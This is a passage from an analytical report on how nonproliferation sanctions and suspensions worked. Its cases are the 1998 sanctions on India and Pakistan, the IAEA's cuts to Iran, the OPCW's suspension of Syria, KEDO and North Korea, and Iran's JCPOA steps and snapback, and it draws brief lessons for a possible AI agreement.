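The direct American measures cost India little. India lost $51.3 million of American aid in 1998, including $12 million for economic development. Fourteen countries suspended bilateral aid, among them Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Canada and Australia, but only Japan withheld large amounts, cancelling $1.2 billion in development loans and $30 million in grants.

Stopping export credits hurt American companies too. The Export-Import Bank estimated that the ban immediately affected about $500 million of American exports to India and might have affected another $3.5 billion if it had continued. A $2.5 billion power plant that Enron was building with General Electric and Bechtel stalled, and a contract for a telecommunications venture between Hughes Network Systems and an Indian company fell through.

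Morrow and Carriere report that India's net capital inflow in April to June 1998 was about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, a fall equal to about 1% of GDP. That is the most the sanctions could have reduced inflows in those months, and the actual effect was probably smaller, since almost six weeks of the quarter had passed before the first test. India could also afford the loss, because it had reserves of $26 billion, enough for six months of imports, and raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. By October its reserves were higher than before the tests.

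Official aid fell only slightly, although it was what foreign governments controlled most directly. India received $991 million between April and September 1998, compared with $1,066 million in the same months of 1997. Over the full financial year, aid fell by 5%. The fall was small because donors had suspended new commitments but kept paying out money they had already promised. The World Bank, for example, typically pays out a project loan over four to eight years, as the borrower builds the road or power station.

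Suppose a lender commits $100 million every year and pays out each loan in five equal annual instalments, starting at once. In any year it pays $20 million on each of five loans, or $100 million in total. If it makes no new commitments for a year, payments fall only to $80 million and stay there for five years, unless it makes up for the missing loan later. A freeze on commitments therefore takes time to reduce payments substantially, and the reduction can last for years after the freeze ends. In 1998 the United States and its partners began to lift the freeze before India could have felt much of its effect.

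Private investors reacted faster. Relative to other Asian markets, the Bombay stock market fell 6% in the three days after the first tests and almost 10% after the announcement of 18 June. It rose about 12% relative to the international market after the Senate voted to exempt farm credits. That exemption can't have been worth much to most Indian companies, so traders presumably took the vote as a sign that the sanctions would not last.

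Foreign investors' opinion of India is easier to see in the prices of depositary receipts, certificates traded in London that represent shares in Indian companies. The receipts usually cost about 10% more than the same shares in India because of tax and trading advantages. This premium disappeared within two weeks of the tests, and in mid-June the receipts cost about 10% less than the shares. After the Senate vote, the two prices were equal again.

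This is good evidence that the sanctions mattered to investors, but they were not the main influence. The credit rating agency Moody's downgraded India on 19 June, the day after the State Department's announcement, so the effects of the downgrade and the announcement are hard to separate. Moody's mainly blamed the lack of economic reform. The Indian market fell 27% between the tests and the end of 1998, while the rest of Asia fell 4%. Morrow and Carriere attribute most of the difference to a lax budget and proposals for higher tariffs, because the market did not recover when the sanctions ended.

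### Why Pakistan suffered more

Pakistan had less American aid to lose than India, because the Pressler Amendment had already stopped aid to Pakistan in 1990. But it depended on money arriving quickly. In October 1997 the IMF had agreed to lend it $1.56 billion, of which $1.2 billion had still not been paid out by April 1998. Pakistan then had $1.4 billion in reserves, enough for about 90 days of imports, and it needed about $2 billion of net inflows during the year to avoid running them down.

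When the United States and its partners held up the IMF loan, private lending to Pakistan nearly stopped. The Islamic Development Bank had been arranging a $1.5 billion rescue with Arab banks, but it made the money conditional on Pakistan settling its differences with the IMF and the United States. By September it could offer only $200 million. Pakistan's reserves fell to $458 million in early November. The rupee fell on the open market from 45 to the dollar in early May to 63 in mid-July. The government had to lower its growth forecast for the financial year from 6% to 3.1%.

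Pakistan's own actions caused some of the economic damage. On the day of its first tests it froze all foreign currency accounts to prevent a run on the banks, and Pakistanis abroad stopped sending money home. The IMF loan was also in some difficulty before the G8 intervened. The State Department reported in June that the IMF had postponed $25 million because Pakistan had missed economic targets. The US International Trade Commission studied both countries in 1999 and found that the sanctions had a small effect on India and a larger one on Pakistan, but it too had trouble separating their effects from those of other causes.

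The sanctions on India and Pakistan were nearly identical, but they hurt Pakistan more, even though it had tested in response to India. Under an automatic law of this kind, the harm to a country depends on how vulnerable it is, regardless of provocation. The worst damage came from the withholding of IMF money, which the law could not guarantee. Without the G8 agreement, Pakistan might have received the money despite an American vote against it.

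### Did the threat work before 1998?

The Glenn Amendment did not prevent the 1998 tests, but it may have delayed them. Ramaswamy Venkataraman, a former president of India, said that India completed preparations for a test in 1983, when he was defence minister, but shelved it under international pressure. He said the same happened in 1995. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the Indian government backed away from a test in late 1995 after strong American diplomacy. Neither account attributes the delays specifically to sanctions, and the Research Service thinks a change of government in New Delhi was probably the deciding factor in 1998.

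According to the Research Service, Pakistan's leaders knew that they had more to lose than India by testing first, and they waited. Once India had tested, the Pakistani public expected them to respond, and they may have hoped that other governments would be more understanding. This suggests that the threat of suspension was enough to keep Pakistan from testing first, but not from testing after India did.

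Two countries are too few to show whether such threats generally deter. Counting the sanctions that governments have imposed can't show this either, because a government that fears sanctions may never do anything to incur them. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 governments want nuclear weapons. Twenty depend heavily on the United States, and the threat of American sanctions stops them all from trying. The other ten go ahead, and sanctions make one of them give up. The imposed sanctions succeeded in only one case out of ten, but the policy stopped 21 of the 30 governments. Statisticians call this problem selection, and it affects any study of imposed sanctions.

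Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) tries to get around this problem by studying which countries started nuclear weapons programmes at all. It combines a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset on American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller argues that Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s through laws such as the Symington and Glenn amendments. If so, countries that depended on the United States should have become less likely to start weapons programmes afterwards, and new programmes should have begun only in isolated countries with little to lose. Miller reports that the data support this. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards.

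Miller extended the argument in a book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) reviewed in *Roundtable XI-9*. One of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann, concludes from the book that sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases (about 14%) once a programme was under way. Miller attributes these successes to miscalculation by the target. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the American threat was credible and gave them up under pressure. Iraq and, for a time, Iran yielded because the penalties were heavier than they had expected.

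The fall in new programmes fits Miller's argument, but much else changed in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. Miller controls for membership and still finds the same pattern, but Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may have changed expectations even among countries that stayed out. Adding a variable for the years after 1970 would not show whether it did, because that variable would overlap almost entirely with the variable for the years after 1976. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, notes that the main exporters of nuclear technology also began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s, though some historians doubt that this had much effect before the 1990s.

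The measure of dependence is also a problem because it counts American troops stationed in the country as well as trade and aid, and a country with American troops may not want a bomb because it already has protection. Protection could explain part of the pattern but not all of it, because it did not begin in 1976, and South Korea and Taiwan had both started programmes despite it. Macdonald also remarks that Miller has better evidence of what American officials threatened than of what foreign governments believed.

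Even with these doubts, the 14% figure is a poor measure of what the threat achieves, and most of the reviewers accept that the threat has prevented some programmes. Bell (2023) also credits American sanctions policy with deterring states from starting programmes, but as one of several policies, including control over civilian nuclear supplies and cooperation with the Soviet Union.

Miller's results concern the decision to start a weapons programme, which India and Pakistan had both taken before the late 1970s. They provide less evidence about whether the threat of sanctions deters a country that already has a bomb from testing it, but they suggest why the threat was weak in 1998. India received little from the United States, and Pakistan had received no American aid for eight years. The United States had already cut off bilateral aid to punish Pakistan for possessing a bomb, so it could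 not threaten to withdraw that aid over a test.

### Certain penalties and room to bargain

Morrow and Carriere wanted Congress to keep the Glenn Amendment unchanged. They cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat is stronger when the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. A president who may choose whether to impose sanctions will always have a reason not to, such as an ally, a war in Afghanistan or an export contract. They would therefore have allowed waivers only through a new act of Congress, if at all.

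But in 1998 Congress relented first. The Senate voted unanimously for the farm exemption eight weeks after the sanctions began, before wheat growers had lost a sale. Taking the decision away from the president had exposed it to pressure from every industry with allies in the Senate. After 1998, a government considering a test would have had reason to expect heavy sanctions that lasted about six months.

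The sanctions were also less automatic than they seemed, because the president first had to determine that a country had set off a device. This was easy in 1998 because India and Pakistan announced their tests, but a small, secret test would have been much harder to establish, and a president who wanted to avoid sanctions could have found the evidence insufficient. Presidents had already done something similar under the Pressler Amendment. They kept certifying that Pakistan had no bomb for as long as Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, although Pakistan probably gained the capability during the 1980s. An automatic trigger in an AI agreement would have the same weakness if it depended on a finding by a government that would rather not act.

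Another defect was that the law imposed every sanction after the first explosion. India had incurred the full penalty on 11 May, so its tests of 13 May brought no further sanctions under the statute, and neither did Pakistan's sixth test. The law of October 1999 corrected this, perhaps by accident, by providing that any waiver would lapse if the country tested again. Each time the president restored some cooperation, India and Pakistan therefore had something to lose by another test.

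The statute's most serious fault was probably that it provided no way to lift the sanctions. Talbott negotiated with both governments from July to November 1998 but could not promise them relief until late October. A government that can't expect relief has no reason to make concessions for it. Andrew Coe, reviewing Miller's book, thinks rewards should work under the same conditions as sanctions, provided that they are large enough and the target receives them only if it complies. In the 1980s, Pakistan expected to get American aid whether or not it gave up its programme, so it kept the programme.

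In an article for the Center for a New American Security, Miller (2019) urged the United States to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful once it reaches a bargain, adding export credits if necessary. He also advised it to put nonproliferation ahead of other disputes rather than withhold relief until the target has changed its behaviour in many areas. The demands of June 1998 went beyond nonproliferation by including Kashmir. India and Pakistan might have accepted a shorter list from Talbott, perhaps an end to testing and a signature on the test ban treaty.

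The advice to make relief prompt conflicts with Morrow and Carriere's advice to make waivers difficult, but a statute could follow much of both. It could require the president to impose some sanctions after a first test and the rest after a second, and allow him to lift them only when the country had met conditions named in the law. The president would then have to impose the sanctions, but could credibly offer to lift them. The penalty would still be lighter than an indefinite one, and a country determined to test might accept it, as India probably would have. Its government had promised voters a stronger nuclear policy, and no sanction the United States could impose alone was likely to hurt it more than breaking that promise.

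## Suspension by international organisations

In 1998 the United States could stop its own aid to India and Pakistan, but it needed other governments' help to delay loans from the World Bank and the IMF. An international organisation can withdraw a benefit for all its members at once. However, it must follow rules that the violator accepted on joining, and the violator and its allies can argue, and often vote, against the decision.

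The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, cut its technical help to Iran in 2007. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in 2026.

### What the founding treaties allow

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute covers states that break their safeguards agreements, which are meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. Inspectors report a violation to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it at once and must report it to all members and to the United Nations. If the state does not fully do so within a reasonable time, the Board may reduce or suspend assistance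 and ask for the return of materials and equipment. Under Article XIX, the General Conference, where every member has a seat, can go further and suspend the state's rights as a member. This requires persistent violations, a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar sequence. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council asks a state to correct a violation by a deadline. If the state fails to do so, the Conference of the States Parties, which includes all 193 members, may suspend its rights and privileges until it takes the necessary action. If prohibited activities could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions. It must bring particularly grave cases to the attention of the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

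The Convention forbids the OPCW to expel a member state. This is sensible, since an expelled state might claim it no longer had to admit inspectors.

### The review of Iran's projects

In September 2005 the IAEA Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance because it had hidden nuclear work for almost two decades. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. In November the Board also set aside an Iranian request for help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak. Boureston and Lacey write in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* that the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

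Iran kept enriching uranium, and on 23 December 2006 the Council adopted Resolution 1737, which banned the supply of goods and technology that could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work or missiles for nuclear weapons. It also limited the IAEA's technical cooperation with Iran to food, agricultural, medical, safety and other humanitarian purposes, and to certain work on light-water reactors. The Council promised to suspend its measures for as long as Iran verifiably suspended enrichment and reprocessing, and to end them once Iran had fully complied. This offered Iran some relief for a partial step, which the American sanctions of 1998 had not offered India or Pakistan.

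The director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had his staff review every technical cooperation project open to Iran. There were 55, of which 15 were for Iran alone and the rest involved other countries. The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) gives the results:

| Staff recommendation | National | Regional | Interregional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 11 | 20 | 2 | 33 |
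| Allow only activities that pass individual screening | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Stop | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

The projects that continued included work on radioactive drugs for cancer, tests for foot-and-mouth disease and a study of the groundwater around Tehran. The staff stopped three national projects, which concerned planning for future nuclear power stations, a new nuclear technology centre, and the use of radiation to treat cables and wires. The 12 projects in the middle group had mixed purposes. One offered training in subjects from farming to nuclear power. The staff would help with projects in this group only if Iran requested a specific activity and they found that it served a permitted purpose.

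The staff had to judge each project by whether it fell into a permitted category, not by whether it could help Iran build a bomb. They stopped the cable project because it was industrial, but let advice on starting up the Russian-built power reactor at Bushehr continue because it counted as safety. Fixed categories left less room for accusations of bias, but some cuts had little to do with weapons. Boureston and Lacey were more concerned about a forum on reactor design and operation, which could have given Iranian experts knowledge useful to banned programmes.

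The IAEA Board approved the cuts in aid to Iran by consensus on 8 March 2007. Some accounts, such as UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid*, put the number of suspended projects at 22, including the 12 that could continue in part. According to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007), developing countries feared a precedent that might endanger their own projects, but they supported the cuts because ElBaradei had recommended them.

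Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told reporters that none of the projects was related to enrichment and that enrichment would continue. He had an interest in playing down the cuts, but enrichment did continue. The agency had avoided helping Iran's enrichment programme, so it had little to withdraw that mattered to the programme. Resolution 1737 lapsed in January 2016 under Iran's nuclear deal. Western governments say it came back into force in September 2025, but Russia and China disagree.

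### Is nuclear assistance a right?

Soltanieh also argued that the cuts were illegal. In a speech to the Board, which IRNA's *Envoy refutes Security Council interference in Iran nuclear program* printed in full, he said that the Security Council was dictating to an autonomous agency whose own staff had already screened the projects. He claimed, without explaining how, that Resolution 1737 violated Articles III, XII.C and XIX of the Statute. Presumably he meant that Article III forbids the agency to make its help subject to political conditions that are incompatible with the Statute, and that the other two articles set out the only ways of withdrawing help or membership rights.

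The UN Charter provides a good answer to this objection. Under Article 48, members must carry out the Council's decisions directly and through the international agencies they belong to. Under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over those under other treaties. The IAEA staff relied on Article 48 rather than Article XII.C, although the Board had already found Iran in non-compliance and could probably have suspended assistance on its own authority. Relying on a binding resolution probably made the cuts easier for reluctant members to accept, since they could say they were carrying out the Council's decision.

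States also disagreed more broadly about whether nuclear assistance is a right or a privilege. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to facilitate exchanges of equipment and information. Boureston and Lacey report that Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela complained during the Board's deliberations that others were using technical cooperation as a political tool. The United States had already taken the opposite view in a 2005 working paper, urging that violators stop using materials they had received and either eliminate or return them. Boureston and Lacey want assistance to be conditional on compliance, and note that the programme also helped states outside the Treaty, which reduced their incentive to join.

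Article IV doesn't fully support either side. It makes the right to develop nuclear energy conditional on compliance with the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons, so a violator has a weaker claim. That right also doesn't entitle a state to agency funding for a particular project. Soltanieh himself complained that the programme depended on voluntary contributions, which is hard to reconcile with an entitlement. But the parties promised to cooperate, and developing countries would have less reason to accept inspections if a political majority could take away cancer treatment or crop research. The exemptions in Resolution 1737 largely met that concern.

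### How the OPCW suspended Syria

Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people. Its government promised to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons, but chemical attacks continued. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN blamed Syrian forces for several of them. The investigation ended after Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate in November 2017.

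Russia had no veto in the OPCW, whose members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks. In April 2020 the new investigation team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine.

On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all its remaining chemical weapons and production sites, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The vote was 29 to 3, with nine abstentions. The decision needed the votes of two-thirds of all Council members, or 28, so it would have failed if two of the supporters had abstained.

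In October the director-general reported that Syria had completed none of the three measures. France submitted a draft decision to suspend Syria's rights, which 46 delegations supported, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* reports that the Conference adopted it on 21 April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The London-based newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Syria, Russia, China and Iran voted against it. The Conference does not count abstentions, so the motion had 85% of the votes. If abstentions had counted, it would have had 64% and failed. The 87 supporters were only 45% of the OPCW's members.

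The OPCW's 2021 decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in either body. The Conference would reinstate these rights once the director-general reported that Syria had completed all three measures. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by all its duties to declare and destroy its weapons and admit inspectors.

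No member had received this penalty before Syria. But a government that had used sarin on its own people was unlikely to change its behaviour to recover one vote among 193. Syria's representative dismissed the decision as based on fabricated reports. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) later described the former government's conduct as more than 11 years of obstruction, a period that includes the years after the suspension.

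In November 2023 the Conference went further and recommended that members prevent the transfer to Syria of certain chemicals, equipment and technology that it could use to make chemical weapons. The vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions. Unlike the loss of its voting rights, this measure could have affected Syria's ability to make weapons. But it was only a recommendation, and the states most likely to supply Syria were among those least likely to follow it.

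### Restoration after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and records to inspectors but did not immediately regain its vote. Resolving every gap in Assad's declaration would take years, and some of the evidence may no longer exist.

The OPCW's members changed the condition for restoring Syria's rights. In October 2025 the Executive Council adopted a Qatari proposal to speed up the destruction of any remaining weapons, and encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued. In November the Conference authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) says that this decision responded to Syria's specific circumstances and set no precedent.

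The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, reports that 67 states sponsored the decision and that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances". The same day, the Council approved arrangements for verifying the storage and destruction of weapons that Syria had recently found and declared with the OPCW's help. However, Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, reports that 19 of the 26 issues OPCW staff had raised about Syria's declaration were still unresolved on 29 June. He stresses that the decision did not certify the declaration as complete or affect anyone's criminal responsibility for the attacks.

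Partners have reason to hold a state to the condition they originally set. If they relax it, the next violator may hope to bargain, and can cite the decision even if it is declared not to set a precedent. But the OPCW had written its condition for a Syrian government that was hiding weapons. By 2026 the new government was the main source of information about those weapons, and continuing to deny it a vote would have punished it for problems it was helping to solve. Restoring the vote did not reward Assad, who had lost power without meeting any of the demands. The case fits the pattern Roberts found in 2001, that compliance mostly returned only when the violating regime had changed.

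Cooperation continued after the vote. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014, according to the United Nations Security Council transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In early November an OPCW team found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Later that month a Syrian delegation was still asking for a timetable to end the exceptional measures against Syria, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. At the end of 2026 Syria had its vote back, but the inspections were not finished.

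### Legitimacy, speed and votes

A suspension agreed by an organisation's members is harder to dismiss as a rival's grudge than one imposed by a single state. Japan acted largely alone when it froze its grants to China in 1995, whereas Iran lost projects by a consensus that included developing countries sympathetic to it. An organisation can also base its decision on evidence from its own inspectors, which meets Iklé's demand for an impartial finding better than a statement by one government's officials does.

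A majority vote gives less of this benefit than consensus. After the 2021 vote, Russia accused Western states of breaking the OPCW's practice of deciding by consensus and of using the organisation as a political tool. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, many of the states that voted against the suspension shared the concern about politicisation and questioned the investigation team's legitimacy. But the evidence against Syria was strong, and a consensus rule would have let Syria block its own suspension.

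This legitimacy comes with delay. Four years passed between the attacks on Ltamenah and the suspension, including a year after the investigators' report. In Iran's case, 18 months passed between the finding of non-compliance and the cuts. NASA took only two days to suspend its working group with India, but reversed the decision within a week. The slower decisions lasted longer, but four years is a long time to wait for a response to a chemical attack. In the meantime, the victims' protection depended on other measures, such as the American-led air strikes of 2017 and 2018.

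The need for votes also limits how much an organisation withdraws. The IAEA kept 33 of Iran's 55 projects running in full, and the OPCW suspended rights whose loss did Syria little harm. A government acting alone can choose a heavier penalty if it is willing to accept the harm to its own interests.

Voting also favours violators that are powerful or have powerful friends. In November 2026 Britain told the OPCW's Conference that Russia was the gravest threat to the Convention, citing nerve agent poisonings and the use of riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called for the OPCW to identify those responsible in Ukraine, an early step in the process that led to Syria's suspension. Members had already used a quicker way to reduce Russia's influence in November 2023, when they elected other candidates to the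 Executive Council and Russia lost its seat. They did not have to prove a violation, but they also set no condition that Russia could meet to regain the seat.

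## How cooperation is restored or lost

Syria got its vote back at the OPCW after its government fell and the other members relaxed the condition they had set. Australia, Japan and NASA restored cooperation without waiting for a government to fall. But in the cases of North Korea, Iran and Russia, halts described as temporary turned into ruptures.

### What makes a suspension reversible

The target must be able to meet the restoration condition by its own actions. France could end Australia's limits on defence contacts by ending its nuclear tests. If the condition depends on a third party or covers every dispute between the two governments, the target has no way to end the suspension.

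Somebody must also have the authority to lift the suspension. NASA could resume work with India within a week because no law prevented it, whereas President Clinton had to wait for Congress in 1998. Who holds that authority can change during a dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, the US Department of Energy suspended some joint nuclear research and meetings with Russia in April 2014, after Russia's actions in Ukraine. The department could have reversed that decision itself, but Congress then required most nuclear security work in Russia to finish by 2018. A year after setting that deadline, Congress banned funding for nonproliferation assistance to Russia unless the government issued a national security waiver.

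Cooperation can be restored only if enough of it survives the suspension. Japan could resume its grants to China in 1997 without rebuilding the whole aid relationship, because it had never cancelled its much larger loan programme. In a longer suspension, specialists find other work, contractors claim compensation and agreements expire. The main agreement under which the United States had helped Russia secure its Soviet-era weapons expired in 2013, so cooperation was already shrinking when the Ukraine dispute began.

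### North Korea and the fuel oil

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium founded by the United States, South Korea and Japan, was to build North Korea two power reactors and deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

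In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, the alternative to plutonium for making a bomb. North Korea later denied the admission. On 14 November KEDO suspended oil shipments from December and said further shipments would depend on North Korea dismantling the enrichment programme completely.

North Korea responded on 12 December by announcing the end of the freeze. It argued that it had received the oil in exchange for the freeze and now needed electricity from its own reactor, although the reactor could produce very little. Ten days later it was breaking the inspectors' seals and disabling their cameras. The inspectors left on 31 December, less than seven weeks after KEDO's decision, and on 10 January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It restarted the reactor and reprocessed about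 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for roughly half a dozen weapons. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The condition for restoring cooperation was a poor one because it required North Korea to dismantle a programme that it denied having, and the Bush administration refused to bargain until it did so. Some officials may not have wanted the suspension to end. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, wrote in his memoir *Surrender Is Not an Option* (2007) that the enrichment finding was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework.

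KEDO also suspended the wrong benefit first. It was supplying oil in exchange for the current plutonium freeze and building reactors in exchange for later steps. It stopped the oil at once but kept building the reactors for another year. If it had delayed the reactors and kept supplying oil, North Korea would have had a weaker excuse for expelling the inspectors, though it might have expelled them anyway.

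The American suspicion had some basis. In 2010 North Korea showed a working enrichment plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and continuing to supply oil would have rewarded a state that was evading the purpose of the deal. But the American response to the enrichment programme ended the restraint on plutonium, which Hecker argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) was the immediate threat in 2002, while enrichment was a distant one.

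KEDO suspended the reactor project for one year in December 2003, then extended the suspension for another year. A small crew looked after the site until January 2006. KEDO terminated the project that May, after spending about $1.5 billion on reactors that were roughly a third complete. North Korea kept the equipment that was on the site.

Some cooperation returned in 2007, when North Korea shut down Yongbyon and readmitted inspectors in exchange for new shipments of fuel oil. This required a new agreement, and by then North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb. It expelled the inspectors again in April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch.

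### Iran's reversible steps

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015 limited Iran's nuclear programme and opened it to unusually close inspection in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and reimposed US sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments.

Iran waited a year and then began a graduated suspension of its own. In the Supreme National Security Council's *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019), Iran's top security body gave the remaining parties 60 days to deliver the benefits they had promised, especially in banking and oil. If they met its demands, Iran would resume its commitments "at the same time and to the same extent", according to the news agency Trend. If not, it would take another step every 60 days. It took five, and then turned to the inspections:

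| Date | Iranian step | What reversing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stopped observing the limits on stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water | Shipping out or diluting the excess |
| July 2019 | Enriched uranium to 4.5%, above the limit of 3.67% | Returning to the limit and diluting the product |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research | Dismantling the new machines, though engineers would keep what they had learned |
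| November 2019 | Fed uranium gas into centrifuges at Fordow, an underground plant | Stopping work there and removing the gas |
| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges | Removing the extra machines |
| February 2021 | Stopped the JCPOA's additional inspections | Readmitting inspectors, who would face a gap in their records |
| June 2022 | Removed the IAEA's JCPOA monitoring equipment | New equipment, which could not recover the missing record |

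Iran's approach was well designed in that its steps were public, came at regular intervals, and began mildly. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Breach Nuclear Deal* judged that the first steps posed no immediate risk, partly because Iran was far from completing a reactor that could use the heavy water. After the fifth step, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif wrote that all five were "reversible" if the other parties carried out their obligations, as IRNA's *Zarif* (2020) reported. He also promised that full cooperation with the IAEA would continue.

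Zarif was right that most of the physical steps could be reversed. Iran could remove centrifuges, and it could send its enriched uranium abroad again, having shipped most of it to Russia in 2015. Centrifuge research was harder to reverse, because a country that has learned to build and run faster machines can rebuild them sooner after dismantling them. A return to the old limits would therefore have given the other parties less time than in 2015.

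Iran's condition for restoring cooperation also depended on governments that could not meet it. Britain, France and Germany wanted to save the deal, but they could not make banks and oil companies risk losing access to the American market. Only the United States could provide the relief Iran wanted, and it had left the deal. Talks in 2021 and 2022 came close to bringing it back but failed.

Iran had little cooperation left to suspend. Its cabinet said it would observe no limits on enrichment, stocks or research, according to IRNA's *Iran Takes Final Step by Abandoning JCPOA Restrictions* (2020). When this brought no relief, Iran enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April, and cut back inspections. By 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The JCPOA's limit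 was equivalent to about 203 kg. The stock included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

### The return of UN sanctions

The Security Council suspended its sanctions on Iran under the JCPOA, but Resolution 2231 of 2015 included a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions as they could block a new sanctions resolution.

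The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but nearly all the other members of the Council held that it had given up the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025. The mechanism was due to expire that October, so they could not wait much longer. They had offered to postpone this deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The Council failed to extend the relief, and the earlier resolutions applied again from 28 September, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

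Snapback removed the need to win votes for a penalty, but it made the penalty hard to remove. The Council would have to pass a new resolution to lift the sanctions, and any permanent member could veto it. Snapback also restored all the resolutions at once, so the three governments could not bring back one, see how Iran responded, and keep the others in reserve. Because Russia and China deny that the sanctions are in force, Iran faces a penalty that not every country applies and has no reliable way to get it lifted.

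### Iran suspends the inspections

By the time snapback took effect, Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA as well as its commitments under the JCPOA. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency until the Supreme National Security Council determined that certain conditions had been met.

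This step changed the legal position because Iran's safeguards agreement is a binding treaty, unlike the JCPOA, which was a political arrangement. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, maintained in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran could not suspend the agreement "under any circumstances". Iran replied in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

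Iran has a serious grievance over the June 2025 attacks and a practical worry that a report on where it keeps its uranium could help somebody bomb it. But a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, and Iran owes its safeguards duties to the IAEA, which did not attack it. Damage also doesn't explain the whole refusal, because the IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the attacks left unaffected. Three are units at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and the agency reported in June 2026 that it had been unable to inspect any of the other ten during the reporting period.

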